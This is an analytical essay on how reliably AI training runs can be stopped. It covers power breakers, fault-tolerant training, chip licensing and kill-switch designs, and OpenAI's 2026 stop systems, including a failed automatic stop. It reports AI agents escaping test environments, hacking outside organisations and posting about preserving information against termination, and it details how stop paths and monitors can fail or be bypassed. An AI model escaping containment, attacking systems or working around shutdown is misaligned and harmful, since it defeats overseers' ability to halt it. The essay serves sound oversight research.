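Now suppose that 10% of each breaker's failures come from a cause that affects every breaker at once, including the upstream one. Poor maintenance or a bad batch of releases could do this. The chance that no breaker opens is

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Adding the independent failures brings the total to about 1 in 7,600. The upstream breaker still reduces the risk by a factor of about 270, rather than 1,000. But the most likely failure now leaves the whole cluster on instead of one-fortieth of it. Using a different make of upstream breaker, maintained by a different team, would help more than adding a third breaker of the same kind.

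How much one live feeder matters depends on the reason for the stop. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, one feeder would power about 2,500. That is too few to continue a very large run at close to its former speed, but it could be plenty to run copies of the model, which might still be acting on other computers.

### Runs that carry on without a machine

*MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance, notes that a single failed GPU can halt an ordinary synchronous run. Cutting power to one feeder should therefore be enough to stop the run. In this respect a training run is much easier to stop than a reactor, which needs most of its control rods to go in.

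The halt may not last, however. *MoFa* describes three levels of automatic recovery: restarting the failed process, moving its work to another server, and rescheduling the entire job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that one such system identified about 44,000 failures in three months. It keeps pre-checked spare servers ready to replace those that fail. A run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of a three-month period training. Software like this would treat a deliberate cut to one feeder as another fault to repair.

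Recovery is also getting faster. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) found that recovery on 64 GPUs took 88 seconds with existing fast methods, most of it spent repeating lost work. The paper's system recovers 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint-based methods it tested. It keeps the model in memory outside the training process and has a second process ready to take over. Killing only the first process would therefore trigger a quick replacement, but cutting the power would stop both and erase the memory. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) brings automatic recovery to reinforcement learning.

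Other systems keep the run going when hardware fails. Meta's engineers found that a synchronous run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and need 10 minutes to recover from each, leaving only 44% of the time for training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes their solution, which divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each holding a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica drops out, and the others continue after a stall of about three minutes. This raises the share of time spent training to 80%. In *MeCeFO* (2025), a neighbouring machine does the failed machine's work as well as its own.

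Meta keeps each replica within one building and places different replicas in different buildings. Cutting the power to one building could therefore slow a run without ending it. But this layout also makes the stop path easier to test, because an operator could trip the feeders of one replica at a time and lose a few minutes of training instead of the whole run.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that separates the parts of a run further. Several "learners" train their own copies of the model, and a central program periodically merges their results. The program needs only a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, to continue. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, a run with eight learners made progress 99% of the time, compared with 18% for a conventional run.

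If a run has M learners and a quorum of K, stopping the merging by cutting off learners means stopping at least

M − K + 1 learners

With eight learners and a quorum of one, stopping the run requires cutting power to all eight, while with a quorum of six, cutting power to three is enough. A high quorum would make such a run easier to stop, but the quorum is a software setting that someone could change. Stopping the central program isn't enough, because learners don't wait for it. In the published algorithm, a learner finishes only when the central program's step count reaches a target, so without that program it could keep training alone.

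The learners can also be far apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. If one data centre shuts down, the run loses only that centre's latest contribution. Stopping such a run dependably requires a stop path at every site. If each of four paths fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the others, the chance that at least one site stays on is about 0.4%.

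### The cost of a false trip

A stop triggered by power loss will sometimes trip when nobody wants it to. Operators already accept a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, so an extra false trip or two each year on a single feeder would add little disruption.

Tripping the whole cluster wastes more training time. Salpekar and colleagues save a permanent checkpoint every 100 steps of about 20 seconds, or roughly every 33 minutes. A sudden power cut would lose half that interval's work on average, or about 28,000 GPU-hours on 100,000 GPUs. Staff would then have to power up the servers, replace any that failed to restart and reload the model. If this took six hours, four false trips a year would use up about 0.3% of the year's training time. That seems a tolerable loss for a dependable stop, though a company racing a competitor might disagree.

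Cooling is less of a problem than in a reactor because accelerators produce no new heat once their current stops. The danger is a partial stop that turns off the pumps and fans while batteries keep the servers running. The stop should therefore cut only the feeders to the accelerators and leave the cooling on. Keeping storage on a separate supply would also protect files from damage and preserve the records investigators need.

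### The shock to the grid

When a large cluster stops suddenly, the grid has more electricity than its customers are using. Frequency and voltage rise until generators and control equipment adjust. In the 2024 Virginia event, according to NERC, frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal and operators had to bring it down, but neither rise endangered the grid.

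A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a line fault in Virginia sent about 3,800 megawatts of load to backup power. Wharton, an engineer at the regional grid operator PJM, reports that the first loss of load raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect from the grid. Grid frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. PJM had previously had load losses of about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024 and February 2025.

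These events suggest that the grid could withstand the sudden stop of a one-gigawatt cluster, at least in a strong part of the network. Stopping every cluster in one area together would be riskier. Data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, can draw over 4,200 megawatts at their peak. If there were time, the cluster operators could open the feeders over several minutes, and they should warn the grid operator in any case. NERC identifies another risk in the load returning all at once, which a latched stop would prevent.

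Grid authorities have begun to plan for such losses. NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, covering AI training sites among others. The actions are not mandatory, but companies had to report their progress on them. They include studying sudden losses of load, whether or not customers start them, and setting up direct communication with data centres. The alert also recommends testing new sites at full load and no load where possible. An operator could use those tests to try a full power stop before any training run depended on the cluster.

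Standards that would bind computing sites of 50 megawatts or more passed NERC's final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to federal regulators in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

Texas already requires some equipment for cutting off large users. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, utilities must be able to curtail most large loads connected after 2025 when the grid operator has to cut off customers to prevent a wider failure. Utility Dive describes installing shutoff equipment as a condition of connecting to the grid. But a switch installed for this purpose would not necessarily stop a training run, because the law aims to relieve the grid, and servers running on their own generators do that as well as servers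 that are off. Another provision lets large users with enough backup generation either use it or reduce their load.

### "No single plug to pull"

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) objects that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull". This is a serious problem for stopping a model already in use, with copies in many places, but less serious for stopping a training run. Even a run spread over several sites uses large buildings with known electrical connections, and its operator can list the breakers that feed them.

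Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a similar distinction in an appendix on emergency shutdown in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They consider shutting down AI systems confined to data centres relatively straightforward technically. If a system had spread to personal computers, someone would first have to find the machines it was running on, which they think could be "effectively impossible".

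For that situation, they list possible last resorts for further research, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons. They are unsure whether any would work, and all would do great harm to people who depend on the same electricity and computers. This is a strong reason to stop a dangerous model while it is still confined to a data centre, and to have the means ready in advance.

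Even a completely successful power cut leaves the saved weights in storage, so the operator still has to control access to every copy and prevent schedulers elsewhere from restarting the job.

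## Off-switches built into AI chips

Anyone with a saved checkpoint can resume a training run on other chips. Some researchers have therefore proposed accelerators that work only while they hold a current authorisation, regardless of their location or power source.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed design. It scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Every block performs some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or steering data one way or another. A block works only while it has some "usage allowance" left:

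1. When the chip powers on, the allowance in every block is zero, so the chip can't compute.
2. Each block generates a random number, known as a nonce. The chip sends the nonces to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks the signature and the nonce on its licence. If both are right, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
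5. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

The block checks signatures with a public key that the manufacturer builds permanently into the circuit. This key can't create signatures, so the chip contains no secret that would let a thief forge licences. The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an already approved one at about 1 in 10^25, even after a million chips have renewed their licences for five years.

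The design treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted. A faulty network or a compromised server could lose or delay a licence but could not forge one.

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, which has 80 billion transistors. To use a chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the operations they perform. Petrie mainly aims to prevent this on a large scale, such as in a secret billion-dollar project with 10,000 or more chips.

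### Licence length and the delay before a stop

A chip needs a licence to keep running, just as a control rod needs current to stay raised. The chip stops if the network breaks, the authorising service fails or the service deliberately refuses a licence. Petrie chose this arrangement because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

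However, a coil releases its rod in a fraction of a second, while a licence can last for days. The allowance is more like the capacitor that delays a breaker's undervoltage release. Suppose each licence permits T hours of work at full speed, and the chip requests the next one when it has m hours left. If the authoriser stops issuing licences, then

m ≤ delay before the chip stops ≤ m + T

The chip is also certain to keep running through a network outage only if the outage is shorter than m. An operator therefore can't have both a quick stop and a long tolerance for outages.

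One of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences a day. If T and m are both 12 hours, the chip stops between 12 and 24 hours after the decision. If they are both one minute, it stops within two minutes, but any outage of more than a minute could halt the whole cluster. Petrie favours licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken link or even deliver licences on a storage device. The workshop report *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves the best licence size as an open question.

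A day's delay might be acceptable for enforcing a treaty on large training runs, but it would be far too long if a model were copying itself to other computers. The delay could also be longer than a day, because the allowance counts operations rather than hours. A spare chip that was powered on but idle would keep its allowance until someone used it.

Cutting the power would solve both problems. Every block starts from zero at power-on, so a brief power cut would wipe out all the remaining allowances. If the authoriser then withheld new licences, the chips would stay off even if someone closed the breakers again, so the stop would be latched as well as fast. For a company that wants to stop its own cluster, combining breakers with licences looks much better than using licences alone.

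### The firmware version of 2024

Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and their respective co-authors proposed this kind of licensing, usually called offline licensing, in January 2024. Later that year, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described a version for existing chips that needed only an update to their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic functions.

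Each licence lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example permits 10^15 cycles, or just under six days at 2 billion a second. The firmware checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the licence's serial number is higher than any the chip has used. It then records the serial number, counts down the cycles and halts the chip at zero.

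Unlike the later design, this design lets an owner store unused licences. A stockpile could keep the chips running for weeks after the regulator stopped issuing licences, and it would survive a power cut. Petrie suggested that regulators could require proof that an owner had used its old licences before they issue more.

The chip also needs secure memory to record which licences it has used, and Petrie thought there might be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit and the chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life. The size of the memory could therefore determine the delay before a stop.

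The biggest weakness is that the firmware enforces the limit. The manufacturer signs each version to show that it is genuine, so anyone who obtained the signing key could install a version with no limit. A flaw in one official release could also undermine the scheme for as long as owners avoided later updates.

The approach was attractive because it could be developed quickly. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that deployment might be possible within a year, compared with two to four years for a hardware version. The H100 appeared to have the necessary security features already. NVIDIA had also restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021, which Petrie thought was probably harder because it required distinguishing mining from other work.

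In another version, from the research organisation RAND, an expired licence would slow the chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of halting it. That would make smuggled chips nearly worthless, but it's a poor emergency stop. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 1% has the arithmetic capacity of 1,000 chips at full speed, which could still run copies of a model.

### A trigger from outside the chip

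In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) adds a circuit to a GPU. The circuit disables or slows the GPU when it receives a 64-byte message from a trusted external monitor. It authenticates the message with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject any message it has already received. It has no software interface through which the operating system or a model could bypass it.

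Forzani tested the circuit in simulations of two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit authenticated triggers correctly, rejected repeated ones and switched the chip's state as intended. It would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Checking a trigger took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at typical chip speeds.

That is far faster than waiting for a licence to expire. But the microsecond covers only the check on the chip, and the monitor must first detect a problem and get a message to the chip. If the message never arrives, the chip keeps running, so this design is energise-to-trip. The simulations are good evidence that the logic works and takes up little space, but they can't show how reliably a monitor would reach 100,000 manufactured chips in an emergency.

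A chip could have both a trigger and an expiring licence, like a Westinghouse trip breaker with its two coils. The trigger would normally stop the chip at once. If the trigger failed, the chip would still stop when its licence ran out.

### What operators could use today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The methods available now include physical inspections, export controls, monitoring of power use, and cloud companies cutting off a customer's access. Ansari puts off-switches inside chips two levels lower, under "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement gets the same technical rating, but Ansari considers it politically speculative.

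*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related device, a tamper-proof cap that would halt a chip once it had done a set amount of computation. Nobody would have to decide to stop the run, but the cap would respond only to the run's size, not to anything the model did. Ansari places this kind of metering under "requires R&D" as well.

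Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A company that wanted the switch only for its own cluster could skip most of the four-year wait by buying new chips, but anyone with older chips could still run a stolen copy of the model.

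Designers might shorten the first period by using parts that accelerators already have. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points to the reprogrammable processors on many AI chips. These processors have direct access to the chip's state and are hard to tamper with. Ansari considers adapting the counters that already measure a chip's activity. This would be the cheapest option but the weakest, because the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them.

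For stronger assurance, Ansari prefers a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would supervise everything entering and leaving the AI chip. It would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks but would be a single point of failure, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also describes an advantage of separate hardware, since tightening the security of a circuit on the main chip could delay the whole product.

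Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block once designers add protection against physical attacks. Ansari may be right, but the extra transistors would probably be acceptable. If each block needed ten times as many, 10,000 blocks would use 5% of an H100's transistors, and 1,000 blocks would use 0.5%.

### One flaw across a whole fleet

None of these designs needs a trained model to carry out the stop, but each depends on something that many chips share.

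| | Depends on firmware? | If messages stop arriving | What a stolen authorisation key allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Yes | Chip stops when its licences run out | Keeping chips running |
| Embedded security blocks | Only to pass messages | Chip stops when its allowance runs out | Keeping chips running |
| Guarantee processor with licences | Yes, its own | Chip stops when its licence expires | Keeping chips running |
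| Outside trigger | Not for the check itself | Chip keeps running | Switching chips off or back on |

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each would contain a billion blocks. If they were all copies of one circuit, they would protect very well against random defects and against someone tampering with them one at a time, but not against a mistake in the circuit's design, which every copy would share. The two latches at Salem had the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

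Such a mistake could let every chip run without a licence or shut down every chip in the fleet. A manufacturer can often correct firmware with an update, but it can't rewire chips it has already sold. However, the ability to update firmware would also let someone remove the limit.

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different methods of checking signatures, others would not use the random-number generator, and some would use no cryptography. Each kind would control something essential, so the chip would stop if at least one kind worked.

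In an invented example, each kind of block has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that lets the chip run without a licence. With one kind, the off-switch has a 1% risk of failing across the fleet. With three kinds whose flaws are independent, the risk is one in a million. But if each kind also has a 1% chance of a flaw that wrongly stops the chip, using three raises the risk of a fleet-wide false trip from 1% to about 3%. Real flaws would be less independent, because the same engineers, design tools and factory might be behind all three kinds.

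Random defects also become a bigger problem with more blocks, because a single dead block can make a chip's results wrong. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail. Petrie expects the methods chip designers use for other repeated circuits to keep this risk under control.

The chips also depend on a shared authorising key. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would eventually stop for good. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, and nobody could replace the matching public key in chips already made. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and storing the keys in specialised security hardware. That hardware may not be enough by itself, since one expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* noted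 that security researchers had broken such devices whenever they got hold of them.

Splitting the authority to issue licences among several people or organisations would protect better against stolen or lost keys. If a licence needed signatures from three of five key holders, a thief would have to steal three keys, and the chips would keep running if two holders lost theirs. But stopping the chips would then require three refusals, so spreading control too widely could make a stop slow to arrange.

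Each time a chip in Petrie's design powers on, its operator can confirm that it does nothing until the first licence arrives, but this doesn't test whether the chip stops when an allowance runs out. Hanford's failed diodes went unnoticed because of a similar gap in testing. An operator should therefore occasionally let the licences of a few chips expire and check that they stop.

Most doubts about security concern owners who have the chips in hand and want to defeat the switch. Ansari doesn't expect any design to withstand every attack by a government with advanced laboratories. The more realistic goal is to make large-scale tampering expensive and ensure that it leaves evidence for inspectors. A company stopping its own training run has an easier task, because its staff want the switch to work. A model or a remote intruder would have to attack through software, unless it persuaded someone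 on site to help. Against software attacks, a check built into the circuit is considerably safer than one in firmware.

### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA opposes all such switches. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) describes the pressure on the company from two governments. China had accused it of putting backdoors in its H20 chips, which NVIDIA denied, and the US was considering a bill on verifying chips' locations.

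NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI clusters, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could do widespread harm. The company says good security uses several layers of protection, while a kill switch creates a single point of failure. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

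The company's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. It let the government read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access damaged trust.

One published reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supports the American bill but agrees with NVIDIA that chips should not have kill switches. It points out that the bill's text rules out requiring them, and that checking a chip's location would not affect what the chip can do.

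Petrie does not mention NVIDIA's argument, but his design addresses much of it by using thousands of blocks, several kinds of circuit and a key that several parties can share. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is also weak, because a licence gives nobody access to the data on the chip. Some risk to secrecy remains because each request for licences sends about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, which could worry operators who keep their clusters disconnected from the internet.

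The objection about hackers is stronger against Forzani's trigger than against Petrie's licences. Someone who stole the trigger key could shut down other people's chips, whereas a stolen licence key could only be used to keep chips running. To shut down chips that depend on licences, an attacker would have to block the authorising service until the chips' allowances ran out. If licences lasted for days, the service's operators would have a reasonable chance of restoring it before then.

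NVIDIA has since introduced its own control, Sentry. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as software on a separate chip that monitors and restricts AI agents independently of the host computer. Lacsina (2026) calls it a kill switch in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*.

NVIDIA's objection about user control is harder to answer with better engineering. Ansari expects many governments to reject a system that lets another country turn off their chips, and considers this the main obstacle to remote disablement. Letting a company hold the keys to its own cluster would avoid that problem, but the public would then have to trust it to withhold its own licences when a stop was needed.

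## How AI companies stop training runs now

OpenAI stopped its models several times in 2026 and published some details of how it did so. These stops relied on software and staff decisions. An automatic stop failed in September, and in November the company announced a new central system for stopping models.

In some cases, staff decided to pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an internal model for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its tests had not caught. It later restored limited access. A bigger pause followed an attack in July on Hugging Face, another AI company. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke out of a test environment and that hundreds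 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped its most advanced models from producing output in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each of these workloads before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned run. So a company can halt expensive work and keep it halted for weeks. These pauses are weaker evidence that it could halt a run within minutes in an emergency.

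### The 30-minute rule

In the same August statement, OpenAI described a rule for urgent alarms. Detectors called activation classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at each token (piece of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

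Pausing when in doubt is a good default, but someone still has to carry out the pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the flagged process "is immediately halted" when the time runs out, but OpenAI's own wording is weaker, with teams "expected to pause" it. If everyone on call misses the page, the run continues, so in that sense the rule is energise-to-trip, with a person supplying the signal.

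The rule is also slow. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of first detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause. A reactor's two-out-of-four logic screens out many false alarms without delaying the trip, whereas OpenAI relied on people for some of this screening. Half an hour is a long time when a model is attacking other computers, though it may be reasonable when a model is cheating on its training tasks.

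OpenAI required this monitoring only for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, and only for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. After deciding on 7 August that another model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as generating the output it checked.

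### The failed stop of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, an agent in a restricted training environment reached an outside service. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for about another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

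Staff can acknowledge an alert without deciding what to do about it. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they should have paused the run about two hours earlier than they did. TechSpot does not explain the delay. Staff may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, as Salem's staff did when they missed their first warning. A display showing whether the job was still producing output would guard against that mistake.

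OpenAI then stopped all inference (running a model to produce output) for its most capable models. Kahn reports that before restarting, the company had to have "validated that the gap is resolved" (the gap the agent had used to get out) and to have done more red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Neither condition mentions the automatic stop. OpenAI chose not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead.

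### Failed trip logic or a stuck rod?

The closest match to a stuck rod would be a server that kept running after a stop command while the others halted. On 20 September the whole run kept going, and the later manual stop worked. That suggests the fault was between the alert and the stop command, where a reactor has its trip logic. Circuit cards in the trip logic account for much of the risk of a failed scram at Westinghouse reactors. Procedure also failed, since the run went on for hours even though a person knew about the alert. Salem's operators took about 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand.

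If the link between the alert and the stop command is broken, any run that uses the link might fail to stop, not only runs on servers with the same firmware. Testing the stop command alone would miss this fault. An operator could check the link by starting a harmless job designed to set off an alarm, then timing how long the job takes to stop.

It is harder to get a failure rate from the event, because that depends on how often the automatic stop had worked before. TechSpot gives no count. The reasoning behind the 3/n bound for a perfect record extends to one failure in n demands:

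(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.7/n

With 100 demands, the failure rate would probably be below 4.7%, and with 1,000, below about 0.5%. If 20 September was the first demand, any failure rate from 5% to 100% would be consistent with what happened.

The event is better evidence about the upper limit of the stop's reliability. If OpenAI's stop had been as reliable as a Westinghouse protection system, which fails 22 times in a million demands, the chance of even one failure in 1,000 demands would have been only about 2%. The automatic stop was therefore probably much less reliable than a reactor's, unless it had already worked many thousands of times.

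OpenAI has since changed its system, so even a good estimate would describe the old one. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that making this documentation as rigorous as it is in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. A count of stop tests and failures would be one of the easier things to include.

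### Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026, according to its *Safety* news page. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that uses inference, including data processing and the attempts models make during training and evaluation. The service stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

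1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop.
2. The next time that job asks for model output, the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the engine refuses the request.

| | Reactor scram | Control Room |
|---|---|---|
| Time from command to stop | About 2 seconds | Up to 35 seconds |
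| If the stop system loses power or fails | Rods go in | Engines refuse requests |
| What ends that stop | Operators reset the system and withdraw the rods | The service comes back |
| What carries out the last step | Gravity or stored pressure | Software in the inference engine |

In 35 seconds, 1,000 agents each producing 100 tokens a second would produce 3.5 million tokens. But detecting a problem and deciding to stop can take much longer, so faster detection would now save more time than a faster gate. The run on 20 September lasted up to 2 hours 48 minutes after the agent reached the outside service. With an alert after 15 minutes and an automatic decision, Control Room would have ended it in about 16 minutes, or about 46 minutes if staff had used the full 30 minutes to check the alarm.

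凤凰网 attributes the 35-second delay to a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the engine doesn't have to check every request afresh. A cached permission is like Petrie's chip licence but lasts a much shorter time. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate, but without the cache, even a brief fault in Control Room would probably interrupt research.

Control Room is fail-closed. According to 凤凰网, engines refuse requests if the service breaks down or if someone turns it off or tampers with it. This protection covers all frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to others. The design resembles a reactor scram triggered by a coil losing its current. But stopping one job while the service is working still requires a message to arrive. If the monitoring system never sends the job's identifier, the job keeps its permission and continues. A fail-closed design would therefore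 not necessarily have prevented the September failure, in which an alert did not lead to a stop.

A separate change addresses that failure more directly. Jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. An automatic step of this kind failed in September, so the new one needs regular testing from the alert onwards.

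When power returns after a reactor scram, the rods stay in until operators withdraw them. According to 凤凰网, however, a Control Room failure blocks requests only until the service recovers, so jobs may then resume without review. Resuming this way is convenient after an ordinary outage but risky if an intruder caused the outage. A job that Control Room has marked as terminated stays blocked while the mark remains, but 凤凰网 does not say who can remove the mark.

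Even a deliberate reset can cause an outage. OpenAI's write-up describes one that affected customers using models such as GPT-4.1 and o3. A software circuit breaker had paused some scheduling, but other programs kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. A training cluster could build up a similar backlog during a stop, so staff should clear the queue before resetting the stop.

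Control Room compares least well with a reactor scram on independence. OpenAI says it built the service to keep working when other systems fail, but a permission check works only on software that requests permission. A compromised engine could skip the check, and so could a program that ran the model another way. These are realistic concerns for a company that thinks one of its models may have critical hacking ability. A breaker on the accelerators' power supply would be a useful backstop because it doesn't rely on the engine.

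Unlike a control rod, an AI model may also act to limit the effects of a shutdown. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that agents posted about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. These posts are a good reason to make sure models can't access the stop path, although they were not a test of whether the agents would resist a stop command.

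### Training that produces no output

Pre-training, the first stage of training, does not use an inference engine to generate new output. The model learns to predict text from a stored collection, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters by comparing its predictions with the real text. The jobs that OpenAI lists as connected to Control Room all use inference, so on that description, the system would not stop a pre-training run.

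It would stop reinforcement learning indirectly. Once the engines refuse requests, the model can't make new attempts at its tasks, and the machines that update its parameters can only use the attempts they already have. If only one half of such a run can stop quickly, it should be the half that produces output, because only those copies of the model can use tools. However, a program that an agent has already started could keep running unless its environment shuts down too.

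How much the gap matters depends on the reason for the stop. A model in pre-training has no tools and can't attack other computers, so stopping it in 35 seconds is rarely important. But if a company or a government wanted to keep a more capable model from being finished, blocking its output would not be enough. Staff would have to end the job through the scheduler or cut its power.

### Learned monitors that trigger simple stops

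Control Room's stop does not use a learned model, because the engine only looks up a job's status and refuses the request. But a learned model may trigger the stop. OpenAI's monitoring uses AI models to judge other models' behaviour, and 凤凰网 reports that these monitors can pause a job directly if the risk is high enough.

The chance that a dangerous run stops automatically is then

chance that the monitor notices × chance that the stop path works

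If the monitor detects 95% of dangerous behaviour and the stop path works 99.99% of the time, the run stops in 94.99% of dangerous cases. A perfect stop path would raise this only to 95%, so better monitoring would help far more.

Using monitors in sequence has a similar drawback. If the activation classifiers flag 95% of dangerous behaviour and the investigators confirm 95% of what they receive, only about 90% of the dangerous behaviour leads to an alert. The second stage reduces false alarms but adds another chance to miss dangerous behaviour. A reactor's two-out-of-four logic avoids much of this trade-off because it still works if two channels fail to respond. Four copies of one AI monitor would not give the same protection, since they would probably all miss the same behaviour.

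Simpler triggers can cover some of the same dangers. A detector that checks whether a supposedly isolated job has connected to the internet doesn't need a trained model, and it would probably miss different things than a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. This coverage is broader than it was in August, but coverage doesn't show how much dangerous behaviour the monitors catch.

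### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

All these timings are from OpenAI, so they don't show how quickly Anthropic or Google DeepMind could stop a run. Other companies also need to be able to stop runs quickly. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

Developers' safety policies deal mainly with when to stop, rather than how. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the right protections are ready. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score well for stating clearly when it would halt and still have an unreliable way of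 halting. To judge that reliability, outsiders would need to know how long the company's stops took, how many tests it had run and how many had failed.

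## What reactor rules and AI bills require of a shutdown path

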